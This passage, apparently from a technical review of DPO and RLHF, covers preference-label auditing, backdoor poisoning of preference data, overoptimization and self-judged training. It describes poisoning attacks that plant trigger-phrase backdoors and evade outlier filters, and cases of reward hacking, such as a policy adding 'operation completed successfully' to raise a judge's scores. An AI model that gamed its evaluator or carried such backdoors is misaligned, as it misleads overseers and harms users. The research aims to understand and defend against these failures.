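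A judge that labels data is as easy to test as one that scores answers during training, and a developer could use paired edits like those in *HERALD*. Correcting it takes more steps because the dataset still contains the old verdicts, so the developer has to relabel the old pairs as well as replace the judge. If no one recorded which version of the judge labeled which pairs, the developer may have to relabel everything. One advantage of a frozen dataset is that the policy cannot write new answers to exploit the judge's mistakes unless the developer collects another round of labels.

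Labels also cover only the answers in the data, whereas a reward model can score any answer. A developer using DPO could train a reward model on the same pairs only for auditing. But the audit's results might not apply to the policy, since Razin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data can rank reworded answers very differently.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited preference data directly. The researchers, who work at Google, examined HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic with 160,800 training pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method looks for labels that conflict with those of similar prompts. A language model first reads a prompt and its two answers, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the labeled choice. Then the model sees a similar prompt with its label before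 making the same prediction. The change is

Δ = log P(label | prompt, example) − log P(label | prompt)

The researchers average Δ over the 15 most similar prompts and compare the result with the averages for those neighbors. A strongly negative result means that the label looks wrong given the neighbors' labels. A strongly positive result can also signal an error, because the model often assigned such labels a very low probability before receiving any examples. Processing the whole dataset took 9.7 GPU-hours.

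Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme pairs, about 5% of the data. Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the neighbor that contradicted it most. It judged the flagged label wrong in 32.4% of cases, versus 14.9% for pairs picked at random. Across the flagged pairs and their neighbors, it found 3,873 faulty records, including some in which a labeler had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

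The method clearly does better than random checking, but if Gemini's verdicts are right, it leaves most errors in place. An error rate of 14.9% across 160,800 pairs would mean about 24,000 wrong labels, and the audit found roughly a sixth of them. Gemini's verdicts are uncertain, though. When the researchers audited the dataset's test pairs, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but at least two of three judge models agreed on only 118, and all three on only 38. No human relabeled the data to settle the disagreements.

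A DPO policy's behavior gives some further evidence that the labels are faulty. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the full dataset and tracked its implicit reward on different kinds of training pairs. The policy came to rank about 71% of the clean pairs as labeled, but only 41% of the pairs that Gemini had marked as errors. It learned the opposite of the label for most of those marked pairs, presumably because the rest of the data taught a conflicting rule. An implicit reward can therefore help a developer find suspicious labels, although it may also rank a pair against a label that is unusual but correct.

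To test whether the repairs improve training, the researchers trained new DPO policies on four versions of the data. The table gives the share of test pairs that each policy's implicit reward ranked correctly. The second column uses the original test labels, and the third covers the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini reversed.

| Training data | All test pairs | Reversed test pairs |
|---|---|---|
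| Original | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Faulty pairs deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without a judge | 68.79% | 72.54% |
| Faulty labels reversed, or pairs deleted if both were faulty | 68.96% | 70.42% |

The largest overall gain is about half a percentage point. These figures come from one full run per dataset, and the differences in the last column amount to at most five pairs. The researchers also continued training from a shared checkpoint with five random seeds per dataset. On the reversed pairs, every policy trained on the repaired data outperformed every policy trained on the original data, so the effect is probably real, though small. The experiment measured ranking accuracy, so it does not show whether the policies wrote better answers.

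Deleting flagged pairs without checking them with a judge worked almost as well as the more careful repairs. Deletion is useful to developers who don't want another model's preferences in the data, but it removed 8,344 pairs, more than half of which Gemini had cleared.

Developers can also test the finished policy directly, without auditing the evaluator or the data. This works with any training method and measures the behavior users will see. It reveals less about causes, since a bad answer could come from a wrong label, from how training generalized the labels, or from pretraining. As the GPT-4o update showed, these tests also help only when developers think to test for a behavior and are willing to act on the results.

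### Whether poisoned preference data do more harm under DPO

If a separate reward model protects the policy from bad data, a DPO policy should be easier to corrupt. Researchers have tested this with poisoned preference data, in which an attacker reverses some of the labels. Many of these attacks are meant to create a backdoor, which makes the policy give harmful answers when a prompt contains a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise.

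*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty et al., 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, is enough to create a backdoor with DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%. On these figures alone, DPO appears eight times easier to poison.

The comparison is uneven. The PPO figure comes from an earlier paper by Rando and Tramèr. The DPO figure applies when the attacker picks the pairs that matter most to training, which requires a DPO policy already trained on clean data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned pairs at random, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%. In their one direct comparison, with 10% random poisoning, DPO and PPO gave similar results.

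The 0.5% figure also depends on the model. The table shows how much worse the policy's answers become when the prompt contains the trigger phrase, as measured by a separate reward model trained on clean data. A larger number means a stronger backdoor. All results are after five passes over the data.

| Policy | 0.5% poisoned, random | 0.5% poisoned, selected | 4% poisoned, random |
|---|---|---|---|
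| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.25 |

Selecting which pairs to poison made a small amount of poisoned data far more effective in all three models. Poisoning 0.5% of the data this way came close to the effect of poisoning 4% at random in Llama, but had about half that effect in Mistral and Gemma. A smaller β, which restrains the policy less, also made the backdoor stronger. The attack was much harder without a trigger phrase and took about 25% of the data even with selected pairs.

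PPO may better resist poisoning when the attacker selects which preference pairs to corrupt. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that the earlier study of PPO found no benefit from choosing the pairs with the largest reward differences. They suspect that training a reward model first and a policy second makes such attacks less efficient. No experiment in their paper isolates this explanation, and an attacker might find a better way to select pairs for PPO.

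Data audits that find careless mistakes may miss deliberate poisoning. The same paper tested several standard outlier filters, which used the model's internal representations, gradients or loss. Most failed to separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones. Removing the pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the selected poison, but missed most of the rest when the attacker had chosen pairs in other ways.

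A separate reward model was useful here for auditing, even though it took no part in DPO training. Its measurements agreed with GPT-4's ratings of how harmful the answers were. However, the researchers knew which data were clean and what the trigger phrase was, and a real developer would know neither. A developer who tested the policy only on ordinary prompts would be unlikely to activate the backdoor.

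Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approach the question mathematically and reach a conclusion more favorable to DPO. They ask how many pairs an attacker must add to the data to make training produce a chosen target policy. For DPO, the number is at least about

(λ/0.28) · (d − √ε)² − N

where d is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference model, ε is how much error the attacker tolerates, and N is the number of clean pairs. The coefficient λ sets the strength of an extra penalty for moving the weights. The researchers compare this minimum with an upper limit on the number of pairs needed to attack RLHF. The further the target is from the reference model, the more pairs DPO requires relative to RLHF.

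Much of DPO's advantage in this result comes from the extra penalty, which acts directly on the policy's weights in DPO but on the reward model's weights in RLHF. When β is small, a small change in the reward produces a large change in the policy. If both models use the same features and β = 0.1, DPO's penalty for a given shift in the policy is 100 times as large as the reward model's. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty (λ = 0), and the formula then gives a negative number, so it sets no minimum.

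The formula can be uninformative even with the penalty. For the 42,537 pairs in the poisoning experiments and λ = 1, the minimum is positive only if d exceeds about 109. In the simplified policies that Nika and colleagues analyze, a shift that large could change the log-probability gap between two answers by more than 200. The theory also assumes an attacker who knows everything about the training process and can construct answers with any features.

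The experiments and the theory therefore address different questions, and neither shows that removing the reward model makes poisoning easier in general. The experiments do show that DPO is vulnerable to carefully selected poison. To test whether a reward model would protect against it, researchers would need to compare DPO with a method that uses a reward model, on the same model and data, with an attacker who selects the most effective poisoned pairs for each.

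## Overoptimization when there is no reward model to exploit

Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO can overoptimize even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The loss keeps falling during training, but the policy's answers improve for a while and then get worse. One cause is that the loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, so it places almost no limit on how likely other answers become. Methods that score new answers from the policy also overoptimize, but the evidence so far suggests their answers lose less quality.

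### The case for removing a learned reward

Gao and colleagues showed that a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. Without a learned reward, there are no such errors to exploit. For this reason, DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company had seen policies exploit these reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them would have taken more computing and complicated the pipeline.

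DeepSeek used rules instead. For R1-Zero, a first version trained only with reinforcement learning, one rule checked the final answer or ran tests on the code, and another checked that the reasoning appeared between the required tags. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did little to keep the policy near its starting point. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition still rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

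DeepSeek did train reward models for general prompts, where no simple rule can recognize a helpful or harmless answer. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had removed one well-known shortcut by balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in this model's training data, but that did not prevent the problem. However, programming is only an indirect measure of helpfulness, and some of the decline may reflect neglect of that skill rather than exploitation of a mistake in the reward model.

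R1 is a good argument for checking answers with a rule when a reliable one exists. It is a much weaker argument for DPO, because DeepSeek used GRPO and scored answers with rules, whereas DPO still learns a reward from preference data. Rules can also fail, as Moya and colleagues found when their checker accepted copied hints.

### Win rates that rise and then fall

Rafailov and colleagues' 2024 paper on scaling laws is the founding study of overoptimization in direct alignment. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven values of β for each. These methods have no proxy score to compare with true quality, so the researchers measured how far each policy had moved from the reference model. They measured quality as the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4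 preferred the policy's summary to the one in the dataset.

As the researchers lowered β and the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. In runs with a weak penalty, the best results usually came after 25% of the data, and further training made the summaries worse while the KL divergence kept growing. The decline therefore began before training had repeated any comparison, so repetition cannot explain it.

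The smallest model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones at the same settings and overoptimized almost immediately. Gao and colleagues had found that a policy's size mattered little in RLHF and that a larger reward model helped. The two results are consistent, since in DPO the policy is also the reward model. IPO, which trains toward a fixed gap between two answers instead of an ever wider one, moved the model less and degraded it less than DPO or SLiC did. The 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

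Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO, d(a − b·log d), also described these win rates well, with about half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The results therefore show that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't identify the exact formula. The study also has no PPO runs on the same data, so it can't show whether DPO's quality peaks sooner than RLHF's.

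Longer answers explain only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues corrected the DPO loss for length, but the policies still overoptimized, perhaps more than before. Length accounted for more of the variation in the implicit reward when the model was small or the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a policy with little capacity relies more on simple cues.

The usual training measurements did not reveal overoptimization. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy was almost unrelated to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no better at predicting the win rate. RLHF has a similar weakness, since the proxy score in Gao and colleagues' experiments kept rising while quality fell. With either method, a developer needs some outside measure of the policy's answers to know when to stop training.

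### Evidence from newer models

Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern with DPO and SLiC on the newer Gemma 2 2B and a different dataset. Evidence from larger models comes mostly from notes on how developers chose their settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open 7 and 32 billion parameter models, describes tests of DPO with different learning rates and amounts of data. Performance improved up to a point and then declined. That point differed between tasks, so a developer who stops at the best point for one task may already have hurt performance on another.

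A larger model can also fail abruptly. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) used DPO to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to favor answers that reflect self-expression values. With β = 0.05, the model began to end its answers by counting upward or repeating itself. The researchers raised β to 0.2 for this case only and kept 0.05 for the 8-billion-parameter model, so a larger model is not always more stable.

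The best evidence comparing offline methods, which use a fixed dataset, with online methods, which generate new answers, comes from a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, as summarized in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Both kinds of method overoptimized as their KL divergence grew, but the offline methods lost more quality. This supports the view that DPO on fixed data is less resistant to overoptimization than RLHF. However, some online methods use the DPO or IPO loss, so the result concerns the use of new answers as much as the use of a reward model.

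### A loss that leaves other answers open

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate a flaw in the loss itself with three possible answers, A, B and C. Suppose the reference model gives each answer the same probability, and the dataset holds two contradictory comparisons: one person chose A over B, and another chose B over A. The DPO loss is then lowest, at 0.69 per pair, when A and B have the same implicit reward. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time meets this condition. So does a policy that almost always writes C, as long as it writes A and B equally rarely. Both policies have the same loss, even though nobody has judged C and it may be a terrible answer.

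The contradiction makes the example easy to solve, but the problem is more general. Each comparison constrains one difference between two answers, while the policy assigns probabilities to an enormous number of answers. Many policies can therefore reach the same loss, and some put most of their probability on answers outside the data.

To test whether training ends at such policies, the researchers built a task with three successive choices of three options each, which gives 27 possible paths. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three of these paths, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently. The researchers chose to use only one comparison, far less data than any real project would use, to exaggerate the effect.

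These comparisons contain no more information about C for RLHF than for DPO. A reward model trained on them would score A and B equally, and its score for C would depend on how it generalizes. With β = 0.1, the best RLHF policy produces C a third of the time if C's score equals the others, about 99% of the time if it is half a point higher, and 0.3% of the time if it is half a point lower. The reward model could be badly wrong, but a developer can look up its score for C and ask people to check it. Under DPO, the probability of C depends on the side effects of updates to A and B.

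### Why DPO's built-in penalty weakens

DPO's loss does contain something like a KL penalty, but it works only near the reference model. Nguyen and colleagues show this by approximating the loss at the start of training. Let h be the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to the reference model. For DPO, the approximation is

0.69 − 0.5·βh + 0.125·(βh)²

The second term rewards a wider gap, and the third penalizes it. If both answers are sampled from the current policy, the third term pushes the policy toward the reference model in the same direction as a KL penalty. If the answers come from the reference model, the two directions match well only while the policy and the reference model are similar.

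Suppose the reference model writes a certain answer once in a million attempts at a prompt, and the trained policy writes it half the time. That answer alone adds about 6.6 to the KL divergence. PPO would sample it in about half of its attempts and apply the KL penalty. A pair of answers drawn from the reference model would include it only about twice in a million, so DPO's loss would almost certainly not reflect the change.

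Nguyen and colleagues checked the theory on a problem with four possible answers. With a large β, the third term and the true KL penalty pushed the policy in nearly the same direction. As β shrank, the agreement quickly disappeared, and the two could push in opposite directions.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

In real DPO runs, the chosen and rejected answers often both become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' likelihood during successful training. The earlier worked example shows how this can happen. The policy gave the chosen and rejected answers log-probabilities of −40 and −45, and the reference model gave them −42 and −41. With β = 0.1, the loss was 0.44.

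Suppose further training lowers the policy's log-probabilities to −47 and −60. The implicit rewards become −0.5 and −1.9, so the margin grows from 0.6 to 1.4 and the loss drops to about 0.22. Yet the policy is now about 150 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer. That probability moves to other answers, and the loss does not determine which ones.

Displacement can be harmless if the probability moves to answers of equal quality. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as "yes" took its place. The outcome was much worse when the two answers had similar meanings. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and made the opposite answer, "Yes", more likely. Each run used a single prompt, and the figures are averages over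 ten prompts at the lowest point of each run.

Part of the cause is the weights that a language model uses to score each token against its representation of the text so far. A DPO step moves this representation in the direction of the weights for "No" minus the weights for "Never". This also raises the scores of other tokens whose weights point the same way.

A made-up example with two weights per word shows why "Yes" can gain. The first weight stands for negative meaning and the second for a casual tone.

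| Word | Weights | Effect of the step on the word's score |
|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0 |
| Never (rejected) | (3, −1) | −5 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +4 |

The step moves the representation by (2, 1) − (3, −1) = (−1, 2), away from negative meaning and toward a casual tone. "Yes" fits both changes, so its score rises most. Training also raises the score of "No" by adjusting its weights directly, so the net result depends on which effect is stronger. Because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, their difference captures little of what made "No" a good answer.

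For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations. They add up the representations at every point in each answer, giving H_w for the chosen answer and H_l for the rejected one, and compute

H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by this score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how far the likelihood of their chosen answers fell. The number of differences between the two texts did not predict this drop.

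The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and labeled refusals as better than harmful replies. Both models already refused often, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, and another model picked the better one. After DPO, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts. Training had made refusals in general less likely and harmful replies more likely.

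Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity prevented the drop and raised refusal rates above their starting level. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful replies each caused the problem when used alone. Razin and colleagues did not run RLHF on the same data. In principle, a reward model trained on the pairs with one refusal and one harmful reply would give low scores to harmful replies as they became more common, and PPO would then make them less likely.

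However, a fall in the chosen answer's likelihood is not always a problem. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before preference optimization. Rafailov and colleagues point out that almost any move away from such a model makes those answers less likely on average. In their experiments, win rates at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only later.

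Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using Cohere models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Policies that kept the likelihood of the chosen answers high recalled facts better but did not reliably write better answers. Policies with slightly lower likelihoods produced more varied output and did better on new prompts. Very wide gaps in likelihood between chosen and rejected answers could make the policy worse.

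Shi and colleagues propose two warning signs that a developer can compute from the policy's next-token probabilities. The first is that the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens become more even and then start to concentrate again, because tokens outside the chosen answers are taking over. The second is a fall in the ten tokens' total probability, which makes the output more random and can cause the policy to mix languages. They tested both signs against quality scores from a separate reward model, which they did not use in training.

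### Defenses with a separate reward model

A separate reward model gives developers several ways to limit the exploitation of its mistakes. For example, they can train an ensemble of reward models and use the lowest score for each answer. Suppose three models score a strange answer at 4.0, 3.8 and −1.0, and a familiar one at 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. The average favors the strange answer, but the minimum favors the familiar one. Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake, which is likely if they share training data or a starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

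Another option is constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues developed to stop training from pushing a reward past the level at which it still tracks quality. The developer has to estimate that level first. DeepSeek set a cruder limit of the same kind by using reward models for only 400 steps. Developers can also correct the reward model itself with new comparisons of the policy's latest answers.

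### Defenses inside the DPO loss

Most defenses for DPO change how the loss treats large shifts in probability. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes chi-squared preference optimization, which replaces β·log z in DPO's implicit reward with β·(z + log z), where z is the policy's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's. At β = 0.1, raising an answer's implicit reward one point above that of an answer with z = 1 requires a z of about 22,000 under DPO but only about 9 under the chi-squared version, so the policy can fit the same preferences with much smaller increases in probability.

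The change does not resolve the example with answers A, B and C, because the loss still includes only A and B. Proofs that such methods resist overoptimization therefore need further assumptions about which policies training can reach. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026), for instance, limits how far apart the implicit rewards of two answers can be, which ordinary DPO does not do.

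A more common defense is to add a supervised loss, which trains the policy to imitate the chosen answer. According to Shi and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron did this. The table shows the worked example with this loss added at two different weights.

| Log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | DPO loss alone | Supervised loss added, weight 0.01 | Supervised loss added, weight 0.1 |
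|---|---|---|---|
| −42, −41 (start) | 0.69 | 1.11 | 4.89 |
| −40, −45 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 4.44 |
| −47, −60 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.92 |

With a weight of 0.01 on the added loss, the total loss is still lower for the policy that has made the chosen answer less likely. Raising the weight to 0.1 makes it lower for the policy that has made that answer more likely. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, adding a supervised loss prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than removing pairs with similar answers did. A policy can keep the chosen answers very likely and still produce bad output, so the added loss addresses displacement better than overoptimization in general.

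Reward distillation, which Fisch and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives the implicit reward a fixed target. A developer trains an explicit reward model, then trains the policy until the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards matches the gap between their explicit scores. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 0.6 points higher, the worked example has already reached its target, and the loss doesn't push it on to −47 and −60. However, the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes, and the developer has to train the network that DPO was supposed to make unnecessary.

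Nguyen and colleagues instead weight each pair by how likely the policy still is to write its answers. The weight is the policy's probability for the chosen answer divided by the reference model's, times the same ratio for the rejected answer, with a cap to stop extreme values from dominating training. In the worked example, the weight starts at 1, falls to 0.14 when the log-probabilities are −40 and −45, and is practically zero at −47 and −60, so the pair stops influencing the policy. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially when β is small. However, weighting can't supply labels for answers that aren't in the data.

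Others adjust the penalty during training. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, choose a value of β for each pair of answers. They mix the outputs of the policy and the reference model to estimate whether a slightly smaller or larger β would separate the two answers better. Their method outperformed most DPO variants on chat benchmarks. It also improved quality more for a given KL divergence than a method that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. However, it gives the policy no new information about unfamiliar answers.

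### Coverage and what it guarantees

Theorists describe the problem of unfamiliar answers in terms of coverage. A dataset covers a policy well if the answers the policy tends to produce are reasonably common in the data. According to Barla and colleagues, the guarantee for standard DPO requires data that cover every policy it might choose. If one of these policies favors answers missing from the data, DPO may choose it even when a much better, well-covered policy is available.

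A pessimistic method, which gives less credit to answers whose quality is uncertain, needs the data to cover only one good policy to guarantee a result nearly as good as that policy. DPO with chi-squared regularization or a supervised loss has guarantees of this kind, but they assume that the developer knows the distribution that produced the answers or has a model close to it. In UltraFeedback, many answers came from other companies' models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available.

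Barla and colleagues avoid this assumption with an ensemble of policies. They split the preference data into separate parts, train a small adapter on each part with a modified DPO loss, and combine the resulting policies. An answer's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any member gives it, apart from a correction for each prompt. If one policy gives an unfamiliar answer a 40% chance and another gives it 0.1%, the combined policy uses the 0.1%.

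To produce an answer, the system samples from one policy in the ensemble and usually rejects the sample if another policy assigns it a low probability. This takes more attempts when the policies disagree. The method consistently outperformed DPO in models from 7 to 34 billion parameters, so developers can use an ensemble without training a reward model. However, they have to run several policies for each answer, and the proof covers only a simplified setting with a finite table of prompts and answers.

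### Whether fresh answers solve the problem

Online DPO addresses coverage directly. If the policy starts to write answer C in the earlier example, C appears in new comparisons, and a low score from the reward model or judge reduces its probability. The KL penalty also becomes more reliable, because training can measure it on the policy's own answers. Nguyen and colleagues note that online DPO requires the reward model and repeated sampling that offline DPO avoids.

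But the labels for these new answers usually come from a model trained on the old ones. An explicit reward model can give C an unjustifiably high score, and online training will then reinforce C. Barla and colleagues criticize both RLHF and DPO for treating an uncertain reward as if it were exact. If two answers have almost the same estimated score but one estimate is much less certain, both methods favor the higher-scoring answer without accounting for the risk that its score is wrong. A KL penalty as weak as InstructGPT's would do little to limit that risk.

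Which method is safer therefore depends on how well the explicit reward model judges new answers, compared with how DPO unintentionally changes their probability. Explicit reward models' advantage on reworded answers favors online training, but their losses on unfamiliar subjects count against it. Swamy and colleagues also found results that favor online training, but they measured the final policies rather than how quickly quality declined.

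Better coverage may not be the main reason that online methods outperform offline ones. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data convincingly explained the gap. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the weakening of DPO's built-in penalty. Their explanation and the coverage argument both predict problems as the policy moves away from the answers in the data, so the two are hard to separate in the experiments.

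The size of the advantage also depends on how it is measured. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) compares offline DPO with Direct Nash Optimization, which trains the policy in repeated rounds, on Llama 3.1 8B. After three rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o was 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for offline DPO. Against an older GPT-4, offline DPO reached 66.4%, higher than the iterative method after one round (61.4%) or two (64.9%). GPT-4o performed some of the training steps and judged the results, so part of the iterative method's gain may reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

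## Training in which the policy judges its own answers

Online training needs labels for the policy's new answers, and the policy can supply them itself. The developer then doesn't need a reward model or an outside judge, but the policy and the evaluator are the same weights, so training the policy also changes the evaluator.

In self-judged training, the policy's judgments become the labels for the next round, so it learns from its wrong judgments as readily as from its right ones. Its wrong judgments cannot change the labels in ordinary DPO, because people or other models supply those labels before training starts.

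### Self-rewarding training

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on its own grades. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy grades each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, with a point each for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average is the answer's score.
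4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair. Ties are discarded.
5. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and the new policy does the grading in the next round.

The policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and 20.4% after two. Its answers also more than doubled in average length, which may explain part of the gain. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier self-rewarding methods do poorly in mathematics. In its method, the model judges individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

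Yuan and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 2, to compare saved versions of the policy and decide when to stop each round, so the training did not depend entirely on the policy's own judgments. They ran only two rounds of self-judged training and left open whether the policy could learn to exploit its own grading.

### Bootstrapping from DPO's implicit reward

A DPO-trained policy can also score its answers without a grading prompt, because it already has an implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, built a method called DICE on this idea. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer gets the score

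β log(π_now(y | x) / π_before(y | x)) − α|y|

Here π_now is the current policy, π_before is the model it started from in the previous round, and |y| is the answer's length in characters. DICE pairs the best and worst answers, mixes these new pairs with some of the original preference data, and runs DPO again with the current policy as the new reference model.

Chen and colleagues set α so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. Without this penalty, the chosen answers were 1,031 characters longer on average. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after two more rounds of training.

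| Further training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| DPO on pairs the policy graded with a prompt | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

Much of DICE's lead over prompted grading comes from the length penalty. After one round with Zephyr, prompted grading reached 15.4%, while the implicit reward reached 13.3% with neither the penalty nor the original data, and 18.9% with the penalty alone. Chen and colleagues also chose β by performance on AlpacaEval 2, so the test's GPT-4 judge influenced the training settings.

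A short calculation shows how this loop can repeat a mistake. The implicit reward measures what the previous round changed. If the next policy reproduces the reward's margins exactly, then

log(π_next / π_now) = log(π_now / π_before) + a constant for the prompt

Each round therefore repeats the previous shift. If one round widened the log-probability gap between two answers by 6, the next widens it by another 6, whether or not people prefer the favored answer. DICE's updates differ from this example because it uses only the winner and loser of each group, not the exact margins. But the original preference data are the only labels in its training mix that come from outside the policy. An even mix of original and policy-labeled data worked best over two rounds with Zephyr.

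The implicit reward judged the policy's own answers fairly well. On 500 pairs, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for an explicit reward model trained on the same data. Lin and colleagues, however, found that an explicit reward model's labels produced better policies over several rounds. Agreement with GPT-4o is an indirect measure, and the two studies used different models and settings. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds, and warn that a poorly trained implicit reward can make the process collapse.

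### Reinforcement learning with the policy as judge

Moonshot AI used self-judging on a much larger scale to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), rules or tests score the answers where possible, and the model judges its own answers on tasks such as creative writing. The report calls the judge a "critic", but it is an evaluator, not a value network.

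Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on preference data to teach it to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt and ranks them by comparing pairs against rubrics, or written criteria. Some rubrics state general values such as clarity, some prohibit known tricks, and people write others for particular kinds of task. K2 can weigh most rubrics against its own judgment.

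The rewards enter a group-relative objective that minimizes the average of

[r(x, y) − r̄(x) − τ log(π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | x))]²

where r̄ is the group's average reward, π_old is the policy that wrote the answers, and τ sets how cautious the update is. If an answer scores 0.2 above average and τ is 0.1, this term is zero when the answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times more likely.

Moonshot keeps updating the judge with K2's latest answers to tasks that have checkable results. This is meant to make it better at judging answers to tasks that don't.

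One of the rubrics prohibits opening with praise for the user, and another prohibits explaining why the answer is good. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) shows why the second rule is useful. A policy trained to predict what a software environment would return began adding remarks such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

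The K2 report acknowledges that its rubrics may make K2 sound too certain when a question is ambiguous, because they reward decisive answers and discourage disclaimers. Updating the judge on math and code would not necessarily fix this, since a correct solution rarely needs a disclaimer.

K2 ranked as the top open model on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes from real users. The ranking is evidence that self-judging did not ruin the policy, but it reflects the whole training process, so it cannot show how much self-judging helped.

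DeepSeek appears to have adopted a similar design. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a set of technical notes on DeepSeek V4, describes a policy that acts as its own reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. The training is meant to improve its answers and its judgments together. For R1, DeepSeek had used separate reward models on general prompts. According to DeepSeek's model card, the company trained specialists in different fields with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then combined their skills in one model.

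### The argument for concern

The first of three premises in the argument against self-judging is that an update meant to improve the policy's answers also changes its grading, because the same weights produce both. The DPO loss on a new pair has no term that keeps the grading accurate.

The second premise is that errors shared by the policy and the judge go uncorrected. Suppose the policy has learned a wrong formula. It gives high grades to its own answers that use the formula, so training makes the formula more common. A separate judge could have learned the same mistake, but here the overlap is inherent because the policy and the judge are the same model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

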